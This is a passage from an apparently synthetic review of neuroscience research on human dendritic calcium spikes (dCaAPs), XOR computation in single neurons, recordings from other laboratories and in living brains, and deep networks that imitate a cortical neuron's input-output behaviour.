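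The cadmium experiment cannot show why the spikes shrink with stronger current, because cadmium eliminated the spikes. A drug that blocks only BK channels would be a better test. If the model is right, the spikes should remain but no longer shrink as the current increases.

The model also produced a first dCaAP in each train that was too large to match the data. Gidon and colleagues left out the additional mechanism that would have reduced it. The measured response curve was based on the first dCaAP in each recording, so the model's channels account for the shrinkage of later spikes better than for the effect that the experiment quantified.

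Gidon and colleagues also did not use these channels in the XOR simulation. In their model that computes XOR, they programmed the spike to shrink directly. Their other model uses channels to produce a shrinking spike, but it has no synapses to supply two inputs.

### Silence through depolarization block

In the 2020 model, the soma fired less but did not stop. In simulations published in November 2026, Li and colleagues found conditions under which it stops completely. They attribute this to depolarization block, a state in which strong excitation keeps the membrane voltage too high for the cell to spike. Sodium channels inactivate during a spike and recover only when the voltage drops, so if it stays high, too few are available to start the next spike.

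Li and colleagues used the shapes of three human L2/3 cells. They gave all three the same electrical properties and the same dCaAP formula as in 2020, including the threshold of −36 mV and the constant of 0.3. Each synapse fired at random times, independently of the others, from 100 ms into the simulation until its end at 1,000 ms. A run counted as XOR-like if either pathway alone produced spikes and both together produced none.

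Li and colleagues used random input of this kind in three arrangements, repeating each 20 times at average rates of 10 and 40 inputs per second per synapse. In two arrangements, they recorded the dendrite's response to synapses either clustered on one apical branch or dispersed over several. In the third, they recorded the soma's response to dispersed synapses. The full XOR-like pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of the 20 runs in every condition.

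In the dendrite, the block comes from the formula, since the model has no dendritic channels that could inactivate. In a case with 15 synapses per pathway, Li and colleagues found that both pathways together kept the dendrite depolarized, so later dCaAPs started from a higher voltage, had a smaller K and drew a weaker current. The soma does have sodium and potassium channels, and the simulation calculates how they respond to sustained depolarization, so the soma's silence is a result of the simulation rather than an assumption built into it.

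That result needs strong input, however. In one example with 140 synapses, the soma kept firing when each synapse was active 10 times per second, but entered block when each was active 40 times per second. Those rates amount to totals of 1,400 and 5,600 inputs per second. The lower total matches that of both pathways together in the 2020 simulation of the soma, where firing fell but did not stop. Li and colleagues describe 40 per second as strong, sustained input rather than typical background activity. The soma can also enter block at 10 per second, but it takes more synapses.

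Depolarization block at the soma does not obviously require dCaAPs either, because enough excitation can hold any soma above the voltage at which its sodium channels recover. Li and colleagues showed that passive dendrites do not produce the XOR-like pattern in the dendritic voltage, since two pathways depolarized them more than one did. They do not describe the same comparison for the soma. It will be hard to know how much of the soma's silence the dCaAP current causes until someone repeats the somatic simulations without it.

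### Why synchronous input fails

The XOR-like pattern disappeared when all the synapses in a pathway fired at the same instant. This happened in the dendrite and the soma, with clustered and dispersed synapses, on apical and basal branches, and in every cell shape tested. A single volley depolarizes the dendrite only briefly, and the voltage returns to rest before a block can develop.

In these models, the two inputs are streams of activity lasting hundreds of milliseconds, and the dendrite's response depends on whether one or both are present. Gidon and colleagues call this computation "anti-coincident", although it does not detect whether two spikes arrive at the same moment. It would be of little use for signals that consist of single, precisely timed volleys. The XOR neurons that Fromherz and Gaede designed in 1993 had the opposite limitation, because they worked only when individual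 spikes were timed correctly.

Real dendrites may be less restricted than the model. In one recorded human cell, dCaAPs also shrank as a transient current (decay constant 80 ms) got stronger. That current lasted longer than a single volley but was far shorter than the 900 ms of input in the simulations. The model's failure with synchronous input may therefore partly reflect its formula, which was designed to match responses to long current steps. An experiment could test this by activating two groups of synapses with varying degrees of synchrony.

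### How independent are the models?

Several publications now report XOR in a simulated human neuron, but they all use the same description of the dCaAP. Kořenek and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the 2020 model by Gidon and colleagues. Li and colleagues wrote new simulations with different cell shapes and input patterns, but kept the 2020 formula. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of models of human L2/3 cells, discusses no dCaAP model except the 2020 one.

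These studies usefully show that the model dendrite still computes XOR with random input, changing input or a different cell shape. But they all rely on the same formula, so if it misrepresents how real dCaAPs respond to synapses, they all share that error.

Some of the newer simulations also go beyond what anyone has recorded. Li and colleagues placed the dCaAP current in basal dendrites and obtained XOR there too, but the 2020 recordings came from apical dendrites only. They also suggest that the ability to compute XOR is intrinsic to neurons with voltage-gated calcium channels. Rat L5 cells have such channels, but their calcium spikes get larger with stronger input, so the channels alone cannot be sufficient. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues more cautiously describe the link between depolarization block and the complete XOR-like response as "model-derived" and call for direct tests in biological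 neurons. Their model predicts that strong, sustained activity in both pathways should cause a long depolarization in the dendrite and a loss of both dendritic and output spikes.

Other work uses the shape of the response curve without modelling a neuron's membrane. *Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations* (2020) gives an artificial unit an activation function based on the dCaAP and proves that a single such unit can label the four XOR cases correctly. The unit is a smooth version of the one that responds only within a strip, so the proof confirms the mathematics but does not show whether cells compute XOR this way.

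Harikesh, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection*, built a physical device based on this idea. Its "dendrite" is a transistor made from a polymer that conducts best at an intermediate voltage, and its "soma" is a circuit that spikes when it receives enough current. Each input is either 15 or 30 microamperes. The device spikes when one input is high and the other is low, for a total of 45 microamperes. It stays silent when both are low (30 in total) or both are high (60 in total). The researchers attached pressure sensors to two inputs and used the device to detect the edge of an object, where one sensor touches the surface and the other does not.

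Here XOR appears in the output spikes as well as in the dendritic part, which shows that a non-monotonic dendrite followed by a threshold is enough to compute XOR. But the transistor has an advantage over a living dendrite, because it passes too little current to make the soma spike when its input is too strong. When both pathways excite a real dendrite, the dCaAP shrinks, but the dendrite stays depolarized and keeps sending current towards the soma. The neuron outputs XOR only if this current is either too weak to make the soma fire or so strong that it blocks firing.

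## What other recordings say about human dendrites and living brains

The XOR simulations all use one formula, which rests on recordings from one research group. To replicate those recordings, another laboratory would need to patch human L2/3 dendrites, inject increasing current, and find spikes that survive a sodium-channel blocker and shrink as the current grows. No such study seems to have appeared, though it is hard to be certain. Other groups have recorded from human cortical neurons in different ways, and their results bear on how typical dCaAPs are and whether human dendrites are special.

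### Sodium spikes in the same class of cell

Gooch, Bluett and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. In *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), they recorded from the soma and apical dendrites of L2/3 cells in human and rat temporal cortex. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite triggered spikes over a wide range of input strengths. The spikes depended on sodium channels and travelled reliably to the soma.

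By contrast, a dCaAP does not need sodium channels, is large only when input is just above threshold, and often does not make the soma fire. A sodium spike that still occurs as input grows is also of little use for computing XOR.

Both sets of results can be true. The brief spikes that Larkum and colleagues recorded in rat L2/3 cells used both sodium and calcium channels, and human dendrites may well produce both kinds of spike. The conflict is over which kind is typical, and a few dozen cells from each laboratory aren't enough to settle that.

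The groups also disagree about what makes human cells different. Gidon and colleagues concluded that human L2/3 dendrites are distinctly more excitable than rodent ones, because steady current evoked trains of spikes in human cells and at most one spike in rat cells. Gooch and colleagues found the same mechanism in both species and attributed the human advantage to the larger, more complex dendritic tree, which has more places where a spike can start. Neuroscience News' *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function* reported the work as evidence that human processing power may come from differences in the "structure and function" of neurons, though the paper's abstract supports a difference in structure better than one in function.

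### A search for XOR with synaptic input

In *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Yoon (2024) studied 172 L2/3 cells from 22 patients, using glutamate uncaging to activate synapses instead of injecting current. A pipette delivers glutamate bound to a molecule that keeps it inactive, and a focused laser releases the glutamate next to a chosen spine. Yoon stimulated spines one at a time, which typically produced 0.1 to 0.5 mV at the soma, and then stimulated up to 35 of them together along 30 to 50 µm of one branch.

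When enough spines were active, the combined response was larger than the sum of the single responses, so the branch did more than add its inputs. Calcium entered the branch at the same time, as expected when NMDA channels open. This happened on basal dendrites, on the side branches of the apical dendrite and on the uppermost tuft.

Yoon also reports that stimulating the tuft never produced an XOR-like response at the soma. This is weak evidence against dCaAPs. The laser moved from spine to spine every 0.12 ms, so it activated 35 spines in about 4 ms. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the XOR-like pattern disappeared when all the synapses in a pathway fired together, so even a cell that behaved exactly like the model could have shown no XOR-like response in Yoon's experiment. The electrode was also at the soma, where a distant dCaAP might produce little signal, and one cluster on a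 thin tuft branch may not depolarize the thick apical dendrite enough to trigger a dCaAP at all. The result does suggest that a single quick volley of synapses on one branch is unlikely to produce XOR.

In some of Yoon's cells, the amplification weakened as more spines became active, but this is not a non-monotonic response. For example, if the expected sum rises from 3 to 5 mV and the measured response rises from 6 to 7 mV, the amplification falls from 2 to 1.4 even though the response is still growing. Yoon attributes the decline in amplification to saturation.

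For each cluster, Yoon found how many spines were needed for calcium to enter the branch and added up their individual effects at the soma. The main finding was that this sum, the threshold as it would appear at the soma, fell linearly with the cluster's distance from the apical trunk. The slope was the same for all three kinds of dendrite. Distance from the soma explained the thresholds poorly. Rat L2/3 and L5 cells followed a similar rule.

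The rule may explain why some experiments on mouse L5 cells found no amplification in side branches of the apical dendrite. Close to the trunk, the inputs needed to make a branch respond nonlinearly may already be enough to make the cell fire, and the output spike then hides the branch's response. According to Yoon, the experiments that reported linear behaviour had stimulated spines within about 50 µm of the trunk.

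### More NMDA spikes, or fewer?

The number of separate nonlinear units in a cell depends on how many branches can produce a local spike without triggering spikes in the others. Eyal and colleagues estimated this number with their models of human L2/3 cells. They defined an NMDA spike as a dendritic voltage of at least −40 mV lasting at least 20 ms, and searched for the largest set of independent spikes that could occur at once. The average was 24.8 spikes for six human cells and 13.7 for three rat cells. Human basal dendrites have more branches and longer end segments, which isolates their tips from one another.

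In these models, a human NMDA spike needed about 20 synapses active together within 20 µm, or 14 on an end branch. Rat cells needed a similar number. By this account, human cells have nearly twice as many local units as rat cells, each about as easy to switch on.

Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, found that NMDA spikes are harder to trigger in human dendrites. (Guilherme Testa-Silva also co-authored the 2018 model.) They recorded from the soma and released glutamate from a fine pipette beside a basal dendrite or an apical side branch, about 150 µm away. As they increased the dose, they looked for a steep jump in the response that disappeared when they blocked NMDA receptors, and found one in three of nine human cells.

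They then stimulated nearby axons, which produced NMDA spikes in 2 of 8 human cells and 11 of 15 mouse cells. The difference is barely statistically significant. If one more human cell had spiked, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

Testa-Silva and colleagues blame the thickness of human dendrites. In the two cells they used for modelling, basal dendrites 150 µm from the soma were 1.34 µm wide in the human and 0.72 µm in the mouse. In a long uniform cable, input resistance is proportional to

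d^(−3/2)

where d is the diameter. Widening a branch from 0.75 to 1.25 µm therefore cuts its input resistance by a factor of 2.15, and a synapse has to supply about that much more current to produce the same voltage. When Testa-Silva and colleagues made this change in a simplified neuron with one dendrite, the synaptic conductance needed for an NMDA spike roughly doubled. Length, membrane capacitance and resting potential had much smaller effects.

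One model predicts similar thresholds in the two species and the other a twofold difference, partly because the models use different synaptic strengths. Eyal and colleagues fitted their human synapses to recordings and arrived at an NMDA conductance of 1.31 nanosiemens per synapse, whereas the detailed simulations by Testa-Silva and colleagues used 0.5 nanosiemens for both species. Stronger synapses compensate for a wider branch. Eyal and colleagues also gave human membrane half the usual capacitance, so that it charges faster, while Testa-Silva and colleagues used the same capacitance for both species.

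Both groups could be right about the number of branches and still disagree about the threshold. The count of 25 is the most spikes the tree could hold if clusters of about 20 synapses were active in the right places. It doesn't predict how many occur in practice. If the threshold is twice as high, each cluster would need about 40 synapses, and spikes could be rarer in human cells despite the extra branches.

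Every type of human dendrite amplified its input in Yoon's experiments, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the low success rate that Testa-Silva and colleagues found in 2022. They required a steep jump in the response, while amplification only requires a response larger than the sum of the inputs. Yoon could also choose the spines and add more, whereas nobody knows how many synapses a stimulated bundle of axons activates, or how close together they are. The human cells that failed to spike in 2022 may have received too few inputs on one stretch of dendrite.

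### Layer 5 cells as stretched rat cells

The first electrical recordings from human cortical dendrites came from the deeper L5 cells. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) patched apical dendrites up to 1,834 µm from the soma and made matching recordings in adult rats.

Voltage fell with distance at about the same rate in human and rat dendrites. A steady signal heading for the soma dropped by half over 456 µm in human cells and 453 µm in rat cells. But human dendrites are much longer. In one rat cell, current applied near the main branching point, 536 µm from the soma, triggered a wide dendritic spike and a burst of output spikes. At a comparable site in a human cell, 1,256 µm from the soma, the dendritic spikes failed on their way to the soma. If a voltage kept halving at the measured rate, 44% of it would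 reach the soma from the rat site and 15% from the human site.

Human dendritic spikes were also narrower and smaller in area. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested whether this came from different channels or from the dendrite's greater isolation from the soma. In rat cells, they used an electrode to hold the soma's voltage steady, which stopped it from firing. The rat's dendritic spikes then became as narrow and small in area as human ones. When they instead held the dendrite's voltage steady and stimulated the soma, the rat cells stopped firing bursts, which most human L5 cells don't fire either. Blocking the interaction between soma and dendrite was therefore enough to make rat cells behave like human cells in these ways.

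Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues also pulled small patches of membrane from the dendrites and measured the current through one type of channel, which opens when the voltage becomes more negative. The median current was 4.6 picoamperes in human patches and 13.1 in rat patches of the same size. A model reproduced the human behaviour when the rat's channels were spread over a longer dendrite, but not when they kept their original density. They describe human L5 cells as approximately stretched rat cells.

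A more isolated upper dendrite can combine its inputs with less interference from the rest of the cell, but it has less influence on whether the cell fires. The coincidence detection that makes rat L5 cells burst may be weaker in human cells, at least in slices. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues mostly analysed spikes evoked at threshold, so their measurements do not show whether human L5 spikes shrink with stronger current.

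Stretching describes L2/3 cells less well. *Of mice and men* compared the branching patterns of 38 mouse and 235 human cells from these layers after scaling them all to the same overall size. The two species still formed distinct groups, because some features of the tree had grown more than others.

### Calcium channels near the soma

The 2020 experiments did not determine which type of calcium channel produces dCaAPs. Szöts, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals*, offer some information about which types human L2/3 dendrites contain. They triggered output spikes at the soma of 43 cells from 34 patients and imaged the calcium entering the apical dendrites as the spikes travelled back.

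The signal grew with distance from the soma, peaked at 50 to 100 µm and then declined. In rodents it peaks at about 100 µm. Drugs targeting L-, N-, R- and T-type channels each reduced the signal. The first three had clear effects only within 100 µm of the soma, while the T-type blocker also reduced the signal farther out. Only two to five cells received each drug, and such drugs are never perfectly selective.

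Szöts and colleagues showed that human L2/3 dendrites have several calcium channels that could produce a dCaAP, and that these dendrites respond to ordinary output spikes much as rodent dendrites do. Their experiment doesn't test dCaAPs themselves, because they recorded no voltage in the dendrite and imaged no farther than 263 µm from the soma, while the electrodes where dCaAPs began were 323 µm away on average.

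### Why the human recordings disagree

The studies differ in where they put the input and where they looked for the response.

| Study | Cells | Input | Voltage recorded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidon and colleagues | L2/3 | current into apical dendrite | dendrite and soma |
| Gooch and colleagues | L2/3 | excitatory input to apical dendrite | dendrite and soma |
| Testa-Silva and colleagues | L2/3 | glutamate or axon stimulation, mostly on basal dendrites | soma |
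| Yoon | L2/3 | glutamate at chosen spines on any dendrite | soma |
| Szöts and colleagues | L2/3 | current into soma | soma |
| Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues | L5 | current into apical dendrite or soma | dendrite and soma |

Most of these results describe different parts of the cell under different conditions, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. An electrode in the soma can easily miss an event that stays in the upper dendrite. A basal dendrite may have different channels from the apical trunk, and a pulse of a few milliseconds tests different channels from a one-second current. The clearest conflict is between the two studies that patched the apical dendrites of L2/3 cells and found different spikes.

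Depth in the cortex is another possible factor, since deeper L2/3 cells need longer apical dendrites to reach the surface. The somata were about 850 µm deep in Gidon et al. and 396 µm deep in Szöts et al. But depth can't account for every difference, because Yoon's cells were at 862 µm on average, almost the same depth as the cells with dCaAPs.

Results also depend on which patients the tissue comes from, perhaps more than earlier work suggested. Lenz and colleagues had compared seven patients and found no significant difference between cells from epilepsy and tumour surgery. Yoon compared 17 epilepsy patients with 5 tumour patients and found several differences. Cells from epilepsy patients had lower input resistance and needed more current to fire. At their own threshold current, they fired 2.1 spikes on average, compared with 3.9 in the tumour group. Their dendrites also needed stronger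 input before they responded nonlinearly, although the effect of distance was the same in both groups. Differences in the depth of the sampled cells may explain part of the gap, and the control group had only five patients.

Most of the patients in the 2020 study had epilepsy. If Yoon's comparison holds for them, their cells should have been less excitable than average, so the disease would be an unlikely cause of the extra excitability that Gidon and colleagues reported. But Yoon recorded at the soma, and medication could affect dendritic calcium channels differently.

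Gidon and colleagues compared dendrites from teenage and adult patients with Larkum and colleagues' recordings from rats four to six weeks old. Dendritic properties change as a rat matures, which is why Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues used adult animals. Age could also explain some of the difference between the trains of spikes in human cells and the single spikes in rat cells.

Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, assessed the first two sets of human recordings soon after they appeared. They called the work ground-breaking, but wrote that the model shows dendrites can compute XOR "in principle". They also noted that one study found human dendrites less excitable than rodent ones, while the other found them more excitable. They thought dCaAPs resemble calcium spikes in the rodent cerebellum and the brief spikes in rat L2/3 cells, with some key differences. They wanted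 side-by-side experiments with identical protocols to find out whether dCaAPs are a distinct kind of event or one end of a continuum.

Later comparisons have mostly found similarities between species. Gooch and colleagues saw the same sodium spikes in both species, and Yoon found similar rules for synaptic input. Testa-Silva and colleagues found a difference, but they attribute it to the width of the dendrites rather than to a new mechanism. In *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, Mahon (2024) reviewed work across mammals and found that the electrical properties of pyramidal cells are remarkably consistent, while dendrites are longer in large-brained species.

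An unusual calcium spike in human cells need not be unique to humans. *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations* describes several kinds of calcium spike in a single cell type of the rat hippocampus. Some follow an output spike as a slow or fast depolarization, and others start in the dendrite, with or without making the soma fire. Whether dCaAPs are specific to humans will remain unclear until someone injects graded currents into adult L2/3 dendrites from several species, including other primates.

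### Do dendritic spikes matter in a living brain?

Neurons in a brain slice can still produce dendritic spikes, but the slice has little of the activity that would normally engage them. Evidence of how living brains use these spikes comes almost entirely from rodents. Testa-Silva and colleagues list studies in living animals that link active dendrites to sensory coding, learning, combining touch with movement, and forming place fields (the locations where a hippocampal cell fires).

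*Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, by Smith and colleagues (2013), is one of the most direct studies of dendrites in living brains. They patched dendrites in the visual cortex of mice while showing the animals moving stripes. The stripes triggered local dendritic spikes, more often at some orientations than at others. Blocking NMDA receptors from inside the cell suppressed these spikes and made the voltage at the soma less selective for orientation.

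The spikes in mice differed from dCaAPs. Gidon and colleagues note that dendritic spikes recorded in living rodents occurred more than 200 times per second, and that the researchers who found them attributed them to sodium channels or NMDA receptors. There is therefore evidence from living mice that dendritic spikes can sharpen a neuron's response, but no such evidence that they reduce the response as input grows.

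It is also hard to tell from such experiments whether the branches work as separate units. A drug inside the cell blocks NMDA channels throughout the cell, so it removes both local spikes and any amplification of the total input. A single nonlinear function of the total can sharpen selectivity even if the branches don't work as separate units. If the summed input is 10 for the preferred orientation and 8 for another, squaring it raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.56.

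The simulations by Ujfalussy and colleagues make this alternative plausible, since one sum and one nonlinear function were enough to predict most of their detailed model cell's voltage. But Smith and colleagues recorded spikes in the dendrite itself, which a single sum cannot represent. It is still unknown how much of the cell's output depends on these local spikes.

Calcium imaging can cover many branches at once, but its signals are ambiguous. *Interpreting in vivo calcium signals from neuronal cell bodies, axons, and dendrites* explains that an output spike travelling back into the dendrites opens calcium channels there. A bright dendrite may therefore reflect local computation or only a spike that spread back from the soma.

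*Targeted Patching and Dendritic Ca2+ Imaging in Nonhuman Primate Brain in vivo* found that output spikes spread strongly back into the dendrites of marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are closer to ours than a mouse's is. Even a single output spike produced a calcium signal in effectively every branch imaged. When the researchers injected current to make six cells fire, the signal grew with the number of spikes. In human slices, by contrast, Gidon and colleagues saw no calcium signal in the far apical dendrite after ten output spikes at 50 per second. The two observations are difficult to compare because human dendrites are longer and background input in a living brain may help spikes to spread.

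If the soma and dendrites usually light up together, independent computation in a branch may be uncommon. But the marmoset images were taken 25 ms apart, and a dCaAP lasts about 4 ms, so a dendritic spike that caused an output spike would look the same as an output spike that travelled back into the dendrites.

Voltage imaging is fast enough to do better, and it has begun to work in living animals. As described earlier, Cornejo and colleagues found in anaesthetized mice that a neuron's branches can hold quite different voltages from the soma, as they would have to if they acted as separate units. Measurements of isolated inputs can't show whether the inputs that make a cell fire are mostly clustered, so that they trigger local spikes, or scattered, so that they roughly add up.

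When Fişek and Häusser wrote in 2020, no one had made any recording from a human dendrite in a living brain. They expected considerable practical and ethical obstacles and recommended macaques and marmosets as the nearest substitutes.

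## Deep networks trained to imitate one neuron

Most of the experiments described so far test one mechanism at a time, so they do not show how complicated a neuron's behaviour is when thousands of synapses are active and all the mechanisms interact. To study this, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to produce the same output spikes as a neuron when given the same input spikes. They looked for the smallest network that could do this accurately.

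The neuron was a computer model based on an L5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. Some later accounts misidentify it, including *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), which calls it a human pyramidal neuron in the same paragraph as the human dendritic spikes that may compute XOR (dCaAPs). The simulated cell had no dCaAPs. Its dendrites could produce NMDA spikes and the L5 calcium spike, which both grow with stronger input. The work on XOR and the work on layers concern different cell types in different species, so neither is evidence for the other.

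### How the imitation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues took an existing compartmental model with 639 compartments and 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, which makes 1,278 inputs.
2. Drive it with random spikes. The average input rate rose and fell during each six-second simulation. At its busiest, the input matched 8,000 excitatory synapses active once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses active four times per second.
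3. Record the voltage at the soma every millisecond, and note whether the cell fired. It fired about once per second on average.
4. Give an artificial network the same input spikes, and adjust its weights until it predicts the recorded voltage and spikes as well as it can.
5. Test the network on simulations that played no part in its training. Repeat with networks of different depths and widths.

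Temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) worked best. Each unit in the first layer of a TCN has a filter, a table with one weight for every synapse at every millisecond of a short window. The unit multiplies the recent input spikes by these weights, adds up the products and applies its activation function. The filter then moves forward by one millisecond and the unit repeats the calculation, producing a stream of numbers. Each later layer applies its own filters to the streams from the layer below, so deeper layers can combine patterns that occurred at different moments.

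Beniaguev and colleagues first tested the method on a model they already understood, the integrate-and-fire neuron. This is a point neuron that adds up its inputs into a total that leaks away over time, and it fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. After training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, a network with a single hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly, as it should for a point neuron. The learned weights were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, although the network wasn't given the synapse types. The weights shrank exponentially for earlier inputs, at the rate set by the neuron's leak.

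### The scores, and what they mean

The L5 cell was much harder to copy. Networks in which only the first layer combined inputs across time did not fit it well, however deep or wide they were. A TCN with seven hidden layers of 128 units each did fit. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

| Simulated cell | Network | Spike score (AUC) |
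|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| L5 cell | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.977 |
| L5 cell | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 |
| L5 cell without NMDA channels | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| L5 cell without NMDA channels | 4 hidden layers of 64 units | 0.996 |

The network scores how likely a spike is in each millisecond. The AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of such predictions, is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

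The cell fires in only about one of every 1,000 milliseconds, so even the near-perfect scores in the table leave room for errors. The seven-layer network's AUC of 0.991 means that, on average, about 9 of the 999 milliseconds without a spike score higher than the one with a spike. For the network with one hidden layer, whose AUC is 0.977, about 23 do. The seven-layer network was clearly better, though the shallow one also predicted spikes fairly well.

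To turn scores into predicted spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cut-off that wrongly flagged 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike, or two false alarms for every real spike. This ratio overstates the error, because a spike predicted one millisecond early or late counts as both a false alarm and a miss. They therefore also compared the timing of predicted and real spikes, and found that the two usually coincided. The seven-layer network's voltage predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 mV and explained 94.6% of the variance.

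Removing the NMDA channels made the cell far easier to imitate. A network with one hidden layer now did as well as one with seven had before, even though the simulated dendrites still had all their voltage-gated channels. To keep the comparison fair, Beniaguev and colleagues increased the number of input spikes to make up for the missing current, which kept the cell firing about once per second. A single hidden unit still failed, so the other mechanisms add some complexity, but the NMDA channels accounted for most of the extra depth the network needed.

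The researchers had reason to expect this because NMDA channels make each input spike's effect depend on where and when many others arrive.

### What the filters showed

The inner layers of a trained network are hard to interpret, but the first-layer filters are easy because each weight belongs to a known synapse at a known time. Some units in the seven-layer network responded to input on the lower dendrites but not on the apical tuft. Others responded to the tuft but not the lower dendrites, and became active when the tuft had received excitation without inhibition during the previous 40 ms. Filters for the tuft tended to be broader in time than those for dendrites near the soma, so the exact timing of tuft input seems to matter less.

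Without NMDA channels, the weights for the tuft were close to zero in every filter. The cell still produced an occasional calcium spike, but tuft activity hardly helped to predict the output. This is a little surprising, since slice experiments had shown that L5 calcium spikes can turn a single output spike into a burst. The random, evenly spread input may have produced few of the strong, well-timed coincidences that those experiments arranged.

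Beniaguev and colleagues also studied a single basal branch, using a model of a mouse L2/3 cell with nine NMDA synapses along the branch. A network with four hidden units could predict the voltage at the soma. One unit added up very recent input near the soma, and another added up recent input near the tip. A third preferred synapses that fired in order from the tip inwards. The fourth responded to a long stretch of activity near the tip together with a precisely timed input closer in.

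The network was trained only on random patterns. When the researchers activated the nine synapses one after another in many different orders, its predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula designed for this purpose. The two-layer model of 2003 treats a whole branch as one hidden unit, which leaves out the order of the inputs. In this network, including the order took four hidden units for one branch. The published study describes a branch as matching its input against a set of templates, each a pattern in space and time.

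### The same cell with far fewer weights

Beniaguev and colleagues call the layer count an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because a much smaller network might exist that their training did not find. They also searched only two families of networks, and thought that other designs would probably do better. To make the search easier for others, they released their simulated data.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023, *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*) suspected that the TCN needed so many weights (about 10 million) because its design poorly matched what a neuron does.

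The integrate-and-fire test shows how such a mismatch can arise. That neuron has two synaptic strengths, a leak rate, a threshold and a reset voltage. The single unit that imitated it needed a weight for each of 100 synapses at each of 80 milliseconds, or 8,000 weights. The network has no memory, so at every millisecond it must recompute from recent spikes the state that the neuron stores in its voltage. The networks that imitated the L5 cell had far more weights. Even the one with a single hidden layer, which looked back over 43 ms, had 1,278 × 43 × 128 weights between its inputs and its hidden units, or about 7 million.

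Spieler and colleagues gave their network a memory. Their expressive leaky memory (ELM) neuron has a set of memory units, each of which keeps a fraction of its value from one millisecond to the next and adds an update:

m(t) = κ × m(t − 1) + update, with κ = e^(−1/τ)

Here τ is the unit's time constant in milliseconds, and training can adjust it. With τ = 25, a memory unit keeps 96% of its value after one millisecond and 37% after 25. A small network with one hidden layer computes the updates from the current synaptic input and the values of the memory units. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

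Spieler and colleagues counted a fit as good enough at an AUC of 0.991, the standard they took from the 2021 study. These are the approximate sizes of the networks that reached it:

| Network | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|
| TCN | 10 million |
| LSTM (an older, general-purpose network with memory) | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The version with branches adds up neighbouring inputs before passing them on. It uses the fact that synapses with neighbouring numbers usually sit on the same dendrite of the simulated cell. Grouping the inputs without regard to anatomy made the predictions worse, so the gain comes from using the shape of the dendritic tree.

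An even smaller version, with 45 branches of 65 inputs and 15 memory units, reached 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters. More than half of these (45 × 65 = 2,925) are input weights. Since the cell has only 1,278 inputs, the branches overlap, and each input is used about twice on average. Spieler and colleagues list this oversampling among the model's weaknesses.

Despite its small size, the network had to be more complex than a point neuron to predict the cell's output accurately. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the predictions became much worse. Accurate predictions also required 10 to 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables in most simple neuron models, and some of these units needed timescales of about 25 ms or longer. The resulting network resembles the two-layer model of 2003 with memory added. Branches sum their inputs, a hidden layer combines the sums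 nonlinearly, and the result feeds into a state that fades over time.

Their result seems at odds with the single-branch experiment, which required four hidden units for nine synapses. Spieler and colleagues take the success of plain sums as a sign that computation within a branch is nearly linear. Both findings could be true if the order of inputs on a branch matters when only that branch is active, but rarely determines whether the cell fires when random input arrives everywhere.

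### Keeping the point neuron and adding interactions

Other researchers have tried to get dendritic effects into a model with no dendrites at all. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Phenomenological Incorporation of Nonlinear Dendritic Integration Using Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Frameworks*, started from a rule that experimenters had found in pyramidal cells of the hippocampus. When an excitatory and an inhibitory input arrive together, the voltage change at the soma is

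V = V_E + V_I + k × V_E × V_I

where V_E and V_I are the changes that each input causes alone. The coefficient k depends on where the two synapses are but not on how strong they are. The product term represents shunting.

In 2019 Songting Li, Douglas Zhou and others extended this idea to many inputs in a model they call an effective point neuron. Each pair of synapses has a coefficient that describes their interaction. With these coefficients, the model could detect coincidences and distinguish the direction of a sequence of inputs.

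A unit with product terms, however, differs from the threshold unit in Minsky and Papert's proof. If it fires when A × B + C × D reaches 1, it computes the feature binding function, which no threshold on a weighted sum of the four inputs can compute. But a cell with 1,278 inputs has 816,003 pairs, and a model with a separate coefficient for each pair would have many more parameters than the ELM neuron. Pairs may also not be enough to capture an NMDA spike, which typically takes a couple of dozen synapses acting together. The effective point neuron shows that a model can treat the cell as a single location without assuming that it computes a weighted sum, and that such a model can reproduce a good deal of what dendrites do.

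### What a layer count measures

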